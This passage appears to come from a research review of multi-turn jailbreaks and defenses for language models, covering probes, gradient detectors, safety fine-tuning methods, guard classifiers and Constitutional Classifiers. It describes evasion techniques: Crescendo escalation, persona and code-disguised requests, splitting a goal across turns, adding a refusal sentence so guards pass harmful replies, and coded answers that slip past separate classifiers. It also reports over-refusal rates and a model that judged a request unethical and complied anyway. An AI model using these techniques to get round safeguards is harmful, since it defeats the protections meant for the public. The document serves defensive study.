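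A user's messages may stay mild throughout the conversation. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), Sheta, Masoudi and two colleagues studied this case with GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients instead of hidden states. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a word of agreement, calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely, and compares that change with the one that known harmful prompts produce. They ran it on the user's messages from conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the model's replies.

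| Attack conversations | Harmless conversations | Messages scored together | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human red-teamers | Synthetic | 3 | 0.98 |
| Written by human red-teamers | Real user chats | 3 | 0.76 |
| Written by human red-teamers | Real user chats | 1 | 0.81 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | Real user chats | 3 | 0.31 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | Real user chats | 1 | 0.50 |

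Successful Crescendo attacks scored no higher than real, ordinary chats, and scored lower when the detector took three messages at a time. This agrees with the suggestion by Bullwinkel and colleagues that the user's messages keep the model in harmless territory. The support is limited because the detector hardly worked on Qwen2.5-7B even for the human-written attacks, with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

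The first two rows of the table use the same attacks, but the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.76 when real chats replace synthetic ones, which were also shorter and tidier. This drop is relevant to the later study, in which Husieva and Alvarez matched topics when they computed their directions but not when they tested them. Their harmless test goals include roasting a turkey and Napoleon's invasion of Russia. As an attack moves toward weapons or fraud, its hidden states would grow less like those of a conversation about roasting a turkey even if the model represented only the topic.

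The result for full conversations is also harder to interpret because the history includes the model's replies, which contain more of the harmful content as an attack advances. The signal may be clearest late in the conversation partly because the model has already provided some of that content.

The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether a model recognizes the harm before it answers. Of the possible explanations for their difference, the mismatch between single-message probes and conversations has the best outside support. This mismatch weakens the evidence that recognition fails. The evidence that recognition survives is also weakened, because the harmless conversations used for comparison were not matched to the harmful ones.

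### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use pairs of conversations that drift in parallel. The two would match in subject, length, style and the kind of answer requested, but only one would end in harm. Chowdhury and colleagues matched single requests this way. Human readers would mark the turn at which each harmful conversation first becomes recognizably harmful, and the researchers would count the model as missing the harm only from that turn on.

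The researchers would also put each final message after an unrelated, harmless history of equal length. In the same conversations, they would measure hidden states at the end of the user's message, at the start of the reply and throughout a fixed reply. They would train one set of probes on single messages and another on conversations, holding out entire goals for testing. A word-count classifier would show how much of the probes' accuracy could come from vocabulary alone.

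If the single-message probes also scored harmful replies as harmless after an unrelated history, and the conversation probes still detected the harm, then the falling scores in the earlier study would be mostly caused by its probes. We would still need to find out how the model uses information about the harm, which requires changing its hidden states.

| | Harm not recognized | Harm recognized but not acted on |
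|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | Paired conversations look alike | Paired conversations differ clearly |
| Start of the reply | They still look alike | The difference has shrunk |
| Strengthening the harm signal at the user's message | Restores refusal | Has little effect |
| Restoring the direct-request difference at the start of the reply | Restores refusal | Restores refusal |

The third row is the decisive test. The last row checks that refusal still works in a long conversation once the right signal reaches it. Each change would need a control with random directions of the same size. The researchers would also have to make the same changes in the harmless conversations, because a change that makes a model refuse everything provides no evidence about harm. They would count a response as a refusal only if the model actually declined, not if it gave a vague answer.

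When the model registers the harm could depend on the attack. In a Crescendo attack, the harm might not be detectable until the reply, while in an attack that names its subject early, it might be detectable throughout. The researchers would therefore need enough conversations of each kind to report the results separately, and five conversations are too few.

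## Can changed training close the gap?

Each explanation of the failure suggests a different remedy. If a model recognizes harm without acting on it, training should strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. If the training data lack variety, developers should add more varied conversations. A remedy's success is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because almost any extra safety training makes a model refuse more.

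For the same reason, an attack result means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the model refuses. RepBend, one of the defenses *HARC* uses for comparison, is an extreme case. It lowered the average attack score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.632 to 0.019, more than any other method did, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in the XSTest sample.

### Linking harm to refusal

HARC, from July 2026, is the most direct attempt to train the link. The researchers first measured how three kinds of single-message attack change the signals for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, both when the model finished reading the request and while it wrote the reply.

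The reply needed its own harm and refusal directions. The harm direction was the average hidden state of harmful replies minus that of replies to harmless requests, measured over the first 32 tokens. The refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies.

| Attack | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal at the request | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
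| Gives the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewrites the request | Below zero | High | High |
| Disguises the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Only the persona attack appears to fit the recognition view's prediction that the model recognizes the harm but refusal is missing. Under the rewriting attack, the model seems to have missed the harm, and it complied even though its refusal signal was high. That result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the refusal signal decides the reply.

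*HARC* concludes that the model recognizes harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. This is not very surprising, since a harmful reply contains harmful text. The researchers also measured each attack's reply signals at the token where they peaked, which makes the recovery in recognition look as strong as possible.

They then fine-tuned models to raise both signals together. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

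$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine with the refusal direction at the template marker that follows, and $m$ is a target of 0.5. If the cosines are 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and most of the pressure is on refusal. For a harmless request, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which pushes both cosines down to zero or below. The same two formulas apply to the reply, with the reply's own directions. The whole loss is

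$$L = L_{\text{request}} + L_{\text{reply}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{CE}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes the model for changing its word probabilities on harmless conversations, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss on refusal text. The researchers recomputed the directions every 200 steps because training gradually changes the hidden states they came from.

The coupling loss raises both the recognition and refusal signals on examples labeled harmful. Despite its name, it doesn't make one signal depend on the other. Because it trains recognition as well as refusal, a better score can't show that only the link between them was missing.

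The average attack success rate over four attacks fell 4.67-fold on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.430 to 0.092, and 4.75-fold on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.632 to 0.133. Each rate is an average of GPT-4o's grades for the replies, from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply with only a warning or some general information gets a 2, which becomes 0.25, so a rate of 0.43 doesn't mean that 43% of attacks obtained the harmful content.

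Much of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. The researchers added the parts of the loss one at a time and tested each version on three of the attacks.

| Training | Llama: attack score | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and the KL term | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
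| All terms, including coupling | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Refusal text and the KL term account for about 70% of the total drop in the score on Llama and half of it on Qwen. Adding the coupling terms roughly halved the remaining score, to 0.120 on Llama and 0.173 on Qwen, and lowered over-refusal. Together, these two drops support the recognition view better than any other result here, since a model that had only become stricter would have refused more harmless requests. Average scores on five tests of general ability barely changed.

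The code attack also fits the recognition view. It left almost no harm signal at the request, so coupling had little to link, and the attack's score on Llama fell only from 0.350 to 0.290, while the score for persuasive rewording fell from 0.655 to 0.010. The automated rewriting attack fits less well. Coupling at the request alone cut its score from 0.470 to 0.080, although the model had shown no sign of recognizing the harm there, and plain refusal text cut it slightly further, to 0.047.

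In larger models, the safety gain came with more over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-72B, the attack score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second set.

None of these experiments tested a conversation. *HARC* lists one of its four attacks, DeepInception, as a multi-turn method, but the evaluation used fixed prompts from each attack's published collection, so no attacker adapted to the model's replies. There is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to conversations, because circuit breakers also respond to harm in the reply and stopped far fewer Crescendo attacks than single-message ones. In the probe readings by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a harmful reply looked more harmless when it followed a long conversation. If those readings are right, the reply half of the coupling loss would have a weaker signal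 in such conversations.

### Training on conversations

More varied training data helps against the kinds of attack it covers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few hundred past-tense examples was enough to stop past-tense questions from working as attacks. It is harder to tell whether training on some conversations protects a model in unfamiliar ones.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that accept images as well as text, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They expanded single requests into dialogues of up to ten turns, in which one model escalated the requests and another wrote safe, useful replies. The models first learned to imitate 12,934 of these dialogues, then went through reinforcement learning on another 2,000. During reinforcement learning, a tutor model graded each reply and wrote the next attack in response. The models therefore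 practiced on conversations that their own replies had shaped, as in the imitation-learning method DAgger.

The reward for a whole dialogue was

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r$$

where $r_t$ is the grade for turn $t$ and $\bar r$ is the average grade. Suppose three replies get 1 and one gets 0. The average is 0.75, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward is only 0.375, so one bad reply costs much more than it would in a simple average.

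Hu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on single messages. Before training, 13% of its test dialogues met their safety standard. Imitating single-message examples raised this to 22%, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 17%. Training on dialogues raised it to 42% after imitation and 56% after reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came from imitating the example dialogues. The model still reached 51% without the tutor's live attacks, but only 24% without the imitation stage.

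However, this standard exaggerates the failure of single-message training. Only a concise, tactful refusal gets the full 3 points. A correct refusal with a lecture gets 2, and a bare refusal gets 0. A dialogue needs an average of at least 2.8 to pass, so a model that refused correctly but lectured at every turn would always fail. By another measure in the study, which counts only replies the judge considered harmful, an estimated 80% of dialogues got through ten turns without a harmful reply after the full training, up from 9%. There is no matching figure for single-message training.

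The test dialogues came from much the same process as the training dialogues, so SafeMT, a benchmark from another team, is a better check on unfamiliar conversations. These are the attack success rates for the smaller model.

| Length of dialogue | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 turns | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 turns | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
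| 8 turns | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The training carried over, but its benefit shrank as the dialogues got longer. The trained model was more than three times as likely to fail at eight turns as at two, a steeper rise than before training. This is roughly what we would expect under the conversation view if training had delayed the loss of safety without preventing it. Longer dialogues in the benchmark may also contain harder requests, which could explain some of the rise.

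Helpfulness scores rose along with safety scores, but this doesn't rule out over-refusal. The judge was told to count a correct refusal as helpful, so a model that learns to refuse well gains on both scales.

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find conversations in which Llama-3-8B, a text-only model, gave harmful replies. The search also estimated how often each earlier turn led to a harmful reply. They then asked the model to write safer versions of the harmful final replies and of its replies at high-risk earlier turns. They paired each original reply with its safer version and used these preference pairs to fine-tune three models with DPO. They did not use two well-known attacks, Chain of Attack and ActorAttack, to make the training data.

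| Model | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | Attack used for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11% → 0% | 14% → 1% | 36% → 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11% → 3% | 13% → 4% | 44.5% → 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% → 16.5% | 57% → 14.5% | 78.5% → 47.5% |

Protection carried over to both unfamiliar attacks and to a much larger Llama model that wasn't used to generate any of the conversations. It carried over less well to Qwen, where nearly half the attacks of the familiar kind still worked. Including the risky middle turns made a large difference in only one of the nine combinations of model and attack. ActorAttack succeeded on Qwen 38.5% of the time with ordinary DPO, compared with 14.5% with the full method. In the other eight, the difference was 7 percentage points or less.

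The dialogue training also protected the models against some single-message attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of automated rewriting fell from 9.5% to 0%, and that of requests in other languages fell from 80% to 42.5%. The rate for requests disguised as code barely changed, from 27.5% to 26%. HARC, a quite different kind of training, left much the same gap, since requests disguised as code were the hardest for it to defend against.

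Yan and colleagues found little change on tests of math, knowledge and science. A rating of conversational quality fell slightly for all three models, by at most 0.43 points out of 10. None of these tests measures whether a model has started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

All three views can explain why dialogue training works. The new conversations contain milder wording, so a model could learn more cues. They also pair refusal with new forms of harm, which could strengthen the link between the two, and they show a model declining after it has already cooperated. To tell the three views apart, a researcher could merge each training dialogue into one message and train a second model on that version, which would keep the content and remove only the practice with turns.

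### What 400 single messages can teach

If models fail in conversations because they were never trained on any, better training on single messages shouldn't help much. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply to encourage and another reply to discourage. The safe replies were mostly short refusals (median 14 words), and the training included no dialogues.

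The method changes which words in a reply matter most during training. It compares the original model with a copy from which someone has removed the refusal direction. For each token $y_j$ of the safe reply,

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j), \qquad G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)$ and $\pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give the token, based on everything before it. A high $r_j$ marks a token that depends on the model's tendency to refuse. The running total $G_j$ passes some credit back to the tokens that lead up to it. If a two-token reply has scores of 1.2 and 2, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 2.2 and 2. The opening token now counts for more, because the refusal follows from it.

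A second term selects up to ten tokens in the reply to be discouraged, choosing those whose probability has risen most compared with the original model. It trains the model away from those tokens and their likely substitutes. A third term penalizes steep gradients, which limits how far each step changes the model. The method doesn't mix in ordinary examples, which developers usually use to protect a model's other abilities.

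Li and colleagues also prove a bound on risk in conversations, which depends on an assumption about what carries over. Let $Q(c)$ be the chance that the next token is unsafe at point $c$ in a conversation, and let $\bar c$ be a point in the training data where the request has the same harmful aim. They assume that

$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(\bar c) \quad\text{and}\quad Q_{\text{base}}(\bar c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{base}}(c)$$

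for the model after training (new) and before it (base). With a small $\varepsilon$, the aim of a request largely determines the risk, whatever the wording or history. The expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation is then at most

$$\big[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\big]\,B + L$$

Here $B$ is the original model's chance of unsafe tokens, summed over the new model's conversations. A fraction $\rho$ of $B$ comes from points with a suitable training counterpart, and training cut the chance of unsafe tokens at those counterparts by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. The term $L$ is any risk that training added elsewhere.

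The bound guarantees an improvement over $B$ only if $\Delta$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$, which is demanding. Suppose that, after training, an unsafe token has a 1% chance at the training point and a 5% chance at the matching point in a conversation. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 5$, so to meet the condition, training must have cut the chance at the training point more than 25-fold, from above 25%. If the chance in the conversation is 10% instead, no cut is large enough, because the original chance at the training point would have to be above 100%.

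So the proof assumes most of what is in dispute. On the conversation view, the history greatly changes the risk even if the aim stays the same, and $\varepsilon$ is large. Li and colleagues didn't measure $\varepsilon$ or the other quantities, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

They trained five models and tested each with seven kinds of multi-turn attack. Two of the attacks replayed fixed messages, including those of the 2024 human red-teamers, and the other five adapted to the model's replies. The table shows the average success rate of the seven attacks. The middle column gives the result for the best of seven other training methods, all using the same 400 examples.

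| Model | Before training | Best other method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

(The published starting figures for Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to Llama's on all seven attacks, which looks like a copying error.)

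TRACE had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. On Qwen-3.6-27B, every other method left the model easier to attack in conversation than it had been before. But some of these methods weren't run at full strength. For example, W-DOOR, the best rival on three of the five models, ran without its token weights or protective examples on the two largest models.

Two choices may make the Llama result look better than it is. Li and colleagues tuned the method's settings on Llama using the same attacks on which they report results. They also count an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful, and the judge sometimes mislabeled replies. In one example from the paper, the model declined to discuss common criticisms of the current president, and the judge recorded a successful defense.

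That example is over-refusal, which the method does increase. Li and colleagues measured the effect on Llama at several strengths of the gradient penalty.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Average multi-turn attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| W-DOOR, a rival that also weights tokens | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| TRACE, weak penalty | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| TRACE, usual penalty | 27.1% | 17.2% |
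| TRACE, strong penalty | 23.6% | 47.5% |

The most useful comparison is between W-DOOR and the weak setting. Both refuse about 12% of the harmless prompts, but one fails in 59% of the attacks and the other in 31%. A general increase in caution can't easily explain that gap. However, XSTest contains only single prompts, so a model could still be refusing far more in harmless conversations. On two standard tests of knowledge and common sense, no model lost more than 1.23 points.

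Removing the token weights raised Llama's average attack success from 27.1% to 50.4%, and adding them to ordinary DPO lowered it from 58.9% to 41.3%. Passing credit backward also matters, since setting $\lambda$ to zero gave 43.6%. These versions all learned from the same 400 requests, so missing data can't be the only reason ordinary training fails to carry over, and what the model learns from each example must matter too.

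The gap is far from closed, since X-Teaming still succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. Its conversations typically ran to 70 turns, so even a reliable model had many chances to fail. If the turns were independent, a failure risk of about 2% per turn would produce the 77% success rate.

### Reasoning about harm before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them an opportunity to apply what they have learned about harm. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that they don't do this automatically. Seven reasoning models and six ordinary chat models identified harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to, but only the reasoning models often went on to comply with such requests.

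In and colleagues trace this to how developers train reasoning. Most training examples come from math and coding, where a model restates the problem and then solves it, with no step for deciding whether to solve it. Telling the models to consider the user's intent first helped too little. In one example, a small model asked for a sexist email wrote that such a message would be unethical, then produced it because the user had requested it.

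Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model computes, but this is a very clear case of a model recognizing harm without refusing. It also agrees with the hidden-state measurements by Weng and colleagues, in which reasoning models represented harm well before they showed any strong tendency to refuse.

The remedy is to train the model to follow a different pattern, in which it restates the request in a sentence, says whether it is harmful and why, and then either stops or solves the problem. To teach this pattern, In and colleagues built 1,000 examples, about 900 of them harmful. For the harmless ones, they kept the rest of the original reasoning after the new assessment. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one graphics card. When they left out the restatement, the model got worse at reasoning, probably because the examples in its earlier training had always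 begun with one.

They report that the trained models were much safer than those from earlier methods across several attacks, with little effect on other abilities. The main risk to watch for is that the models refuse harmless requests, because the training data had nine harmful examples for every harmless one.

This result favors the recognition view, because 1,000 examples couldn't have taught the models much about harm if they already recognized it. Each example does supply a new cue by stating a verdict before the refusal, but the model has to produce that verdict itself. The verdict concerns a single query, so if a conversation splits a harmful goal into parts, the model could correctly judge every part harmless and still supply the whole.

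### Which results separate the views

The results from TRACE count most clearly against the claim that a model must practice on conversations to become safer in them. The trained models still failed in more than a quarter of the attacks, however, and dialogue training might prevent some of those failures. Nobody has yet compared training with and without dialogues on the same model with the same attacks.

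The same results are hard to explain on the wording view. All the methods were given the same requests, with the same surface cues, yet their protection of Llama differed by a factor of two. The new objective could have made the model respond to fainter cues, but this is less likely because the model refused only slightly more harmless lookalikes under the weak-penalty setting than under W-DOOR.

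HARC gives the recognition view its most specific support, because coupling helped least against the attack that left the least harm to recognize. HARC's four training versions still need to be tested against a gradual attack such as Crescendo. If the recognition view is right about conversations, coupling should again halve the attack success rate that remains after training with refusal text and the KL term. If a long history weakens the harm signal itself, the versions with and without coupling should fail about equally often.

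## Can harm be judged from the conversation, the request or the answer?

Training a model to refuse more often helps only when refusing is the right response, which can be hard to tell on an oblique path. A question about how a past fraud worked might come from a bank clerk or a fraudster, and the true answer is the same for both. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle. Some of the gap between how models respond to direct and indirect requests may therefore reflect reasonable judgment rather than a failure of training.

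### When the user's purpose is unclear

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studies users who ask harmful-looking questions for harmless purposes. The researchers paired each of 398 such questions with a harmless purpose and listed the information that would serve it, about 18 items per question. A simulated user then talked to 14 models. In some conversations the user explained the purpose along the way, and in others the user only objected, rephrased the question or made neutral remarks.

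| Model | Needed information in first reply | With purpose stated at the start | After explaining over several turns | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Explaining helped the user a great deal, but it also led to more harmful content. Counting the worst of about four replies instead of one accounts for only some of the increase, because harm scores rose less for every model in conversations of the same lengths without an explanation.

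Every user in this experiment had a harmless purpose, so the models weren't wrong to believe them. But the harmful replies contained material that the judge considered dangerous no matter who asked for it. A dishonest user can give the same explanation, and a chatbot has no way to check it.

An early refusal didn't offer lasting protection either. Once the user had explained, conversations that began with a refusal ended with about the same harm score as the rest, between 3.0 and 3.3 out of 5.

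The usual reply to the argument from ambiguity is that a safeguard can judge the model's answer before the user sees it, even if the user's intent is unclear. This works well when one answer contains all the harm, but less well when the harm is spread over several answers.

### A surprise party

Suppose a family uses a chatbot to plan a surprise party for Maya and tells it to keep the restaurant secret from her. Maya asks where the party is, and the chatbot declines to say. She then asks which restaurants in town can seat thirty people, which of those serve vegetarian food, and which of those are fully booked on Saturday. The chatbot names one restaurant, so Maya learns where the party is.

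| What a safeguard checks | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Latest request | A question about free tables | Maya has been narrowing down a list |
| Answer | The name of a restaurant | The name gives away the secret |
| Whole conversation | A declined question, then a narrowing search | Whether Maya wants the secret or a table for a dinner of her own |

If the last reply had described the party in full, checking the answer would have been enough, no matter how Maya had asked. But if she had split her questions across three chats, checking any one entire chat would have missed the pattern.

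*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this kind of movement intent drift, where a conversation's goal shifts through small steps that each seem reasonable. One of its signals is the distance between the current topic and the original purpose. But distance alone is a weak indicator of harm, because a cousin who starts with restaurants and ends up asking about train times has drifted further than Maya without asking for anything harmful.

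A safeguard can also combine checks. In the labeling scheme of *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a model reads a whole conversation, labels the intent and the content separately, and flags the conversation if either is harmful. This catches more harmful conversations but also raises more false alarms. If each label wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and the mistakes are independent, the combination wrongly flags almost 10%.

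### Checking the answer

OpenAI's safe completions are the best-documented attempt to base safety training on the model's answers. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier rather than, as before, whether the prompt sought advice for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues taught the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

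A controlled experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on openly malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Outside reviewers who compared the two models on 2,000 prompts rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

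GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. In a test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness scores but not how often the trained model declines harmless requests. Their main tests also grade one reply at a time, so they can't show whether a model would notice harm spread across several replies. Intent still matters under the policy. If a user openly says they want to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give to anyone else.

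Developers can also have a separate model, called a guard, check each answer. Guards can learn shortcuts of their own, as Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They audited the training data for WildGuard, which includes 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. About half of these replies (10,651) were refusals, and none of the refusals were labeled harmful. In the data for another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. A guard trained on such data can do well by treating any expression of refusal as a sign of safety.

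Feng and colleagues then added a sentence of refusal to harmful replies without changing the harmful content. The table shows how many of the harmful replies in a test set each guard caught before this change but passed after it. For comparison, the researchers also added sentences unrelated to refusal.

| Guard | Passed with a refusal sentence | Passed with an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
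| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67% of the harmful replies before the sentence was added, and the addition made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. The last two guards were trained on Aegis2, a dataset with a wider variety of safe replies, including warnings and offers of other help. The comparison suggests that the training data caused the shortcut, but doesn't prove it, because the guards differ in other ways too.

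The shortcut matters for conversations because a model may express reluctance and then answer anyway. It could also lower published attack success rates, since researchers use guards as judges. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

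### Why longer context can hurt

A September 2026 study found that reading more of the conversation to catch drift can make detection worse. Sheta and colleagues used GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, to compare 537 conversations by human red-teamers with harmless ones. The detector scored the user's messages in groups of a fixed size and kept the highest score in each conversation.

With groups of three, AUROC fell from 0.98 against synthetic harmless conversations to 0.76 against real ones. The practical problem is worse than that drop suggests. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. A few of the real conversations contained attempts to trick a model, but too few to explain such a high rate.

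| User messages scored together | AUROC against real chats | Attacks caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 40% |
| All | 0.74 | 32% |

Short groups of messages did better even in long conversations. With seven or more user messages, AUROC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full set.

Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. GradSafe measures how closely the gradient for a text lines up with a typical gradient for harmful prompts. Suppose one message lines up perfectly, the others are unrelated to it and to each other, and the gradient for the combined text is simply their average. With $n$ messages of equal weight, the score is

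$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 1 for the harmful message alone, 0.58 when the detector reads it with two others, and 0.33 when it reads it with eight others. Real gradients don't combine this neatly, but the example shows how harmless text can hide a strong signal without removing it.

Short groups also raise the risk of false alarms, because every message is another chance for one. If a harmless message has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, a conversation with 20 independent harmless messages has a 33% chance of at least one. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that account for length, though their reason is the dilution in long conversations.

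Context may still be useful despite this result. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the detector hardly worked, the full set of messages did best. Single messages didn't help against successful Crescendo attacks, because the harmful content in those usually appears in the model's replies, which the detector ignored. On Llama, joining all the user's messages into one text made detection worse, but the detector was designed to read single prompts. Building a new reference gradient from conversations didn't help in a small trial.

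Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, also dropped the model's replies, but trained guards on the shortened text. This cut the input from about 3,200 tokens to 175 per conversation. The share of attacks that Qwen3Guard caught rose from 54.9% to 93.8%. Even with the best format for each, the share fell for the other two guards, from 99.0% to 87.8% for Nemotron and from 75.1% to 24.5% for Llama Guard.

The Qwen result looks fragile because changing only the format of the list lowered it to 33.6%. The guard seems to have learned something about layout. Kim gives no false-alarm rate for this benchmark, and a guard that flagged everything would catch 100% of attacks. On a second set of 195 conversations, Llama Guard caught 98% of attacks with 1% to 2% false alarms, so such figures depend heavily on the test. Kim acknowledges that dropping the replies may hide signs that the model has begun to comply.

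### Reading both sides

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Both methods exploit the separation between the classifiers. A classifier that sees only the answer can miss its meaning, just as the restaurant's name means nothing without Maya's first question.

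Their replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the conversation along with the reply as the model writes it. To reduce the computation this requires, they added a probe that reads the model's hidden states, as Zhao and colleagues' detector does. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system blocks the reply.

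Training the probe raised a problem that also applies to gradual drift. Each training exchange has one label, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training teaches the probe that the opening is 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

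where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's harm score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If an exchange has just two scores, −3 early on and 2 later, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993. The harmful label then has almost no effect on the innocent opening.

Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack that worked on more than five of them counted as a serious failure.

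| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The failure rates come from very few cases. The exchange classifier had two serious failures in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old system's rate, so that difference alone could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000, less than half the old rate. The tests also differed in the models being guarded and in some of the questions. Nobody in the bounty program found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the final system, but experts outside the program had found such attacks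 against the two-classifier version.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries. That drop is from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. From the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is a share of all traffic, so it includes any correct refusals. If one exchange in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the classifier caught it, 49 of the 50 refusals would still be false alarms.

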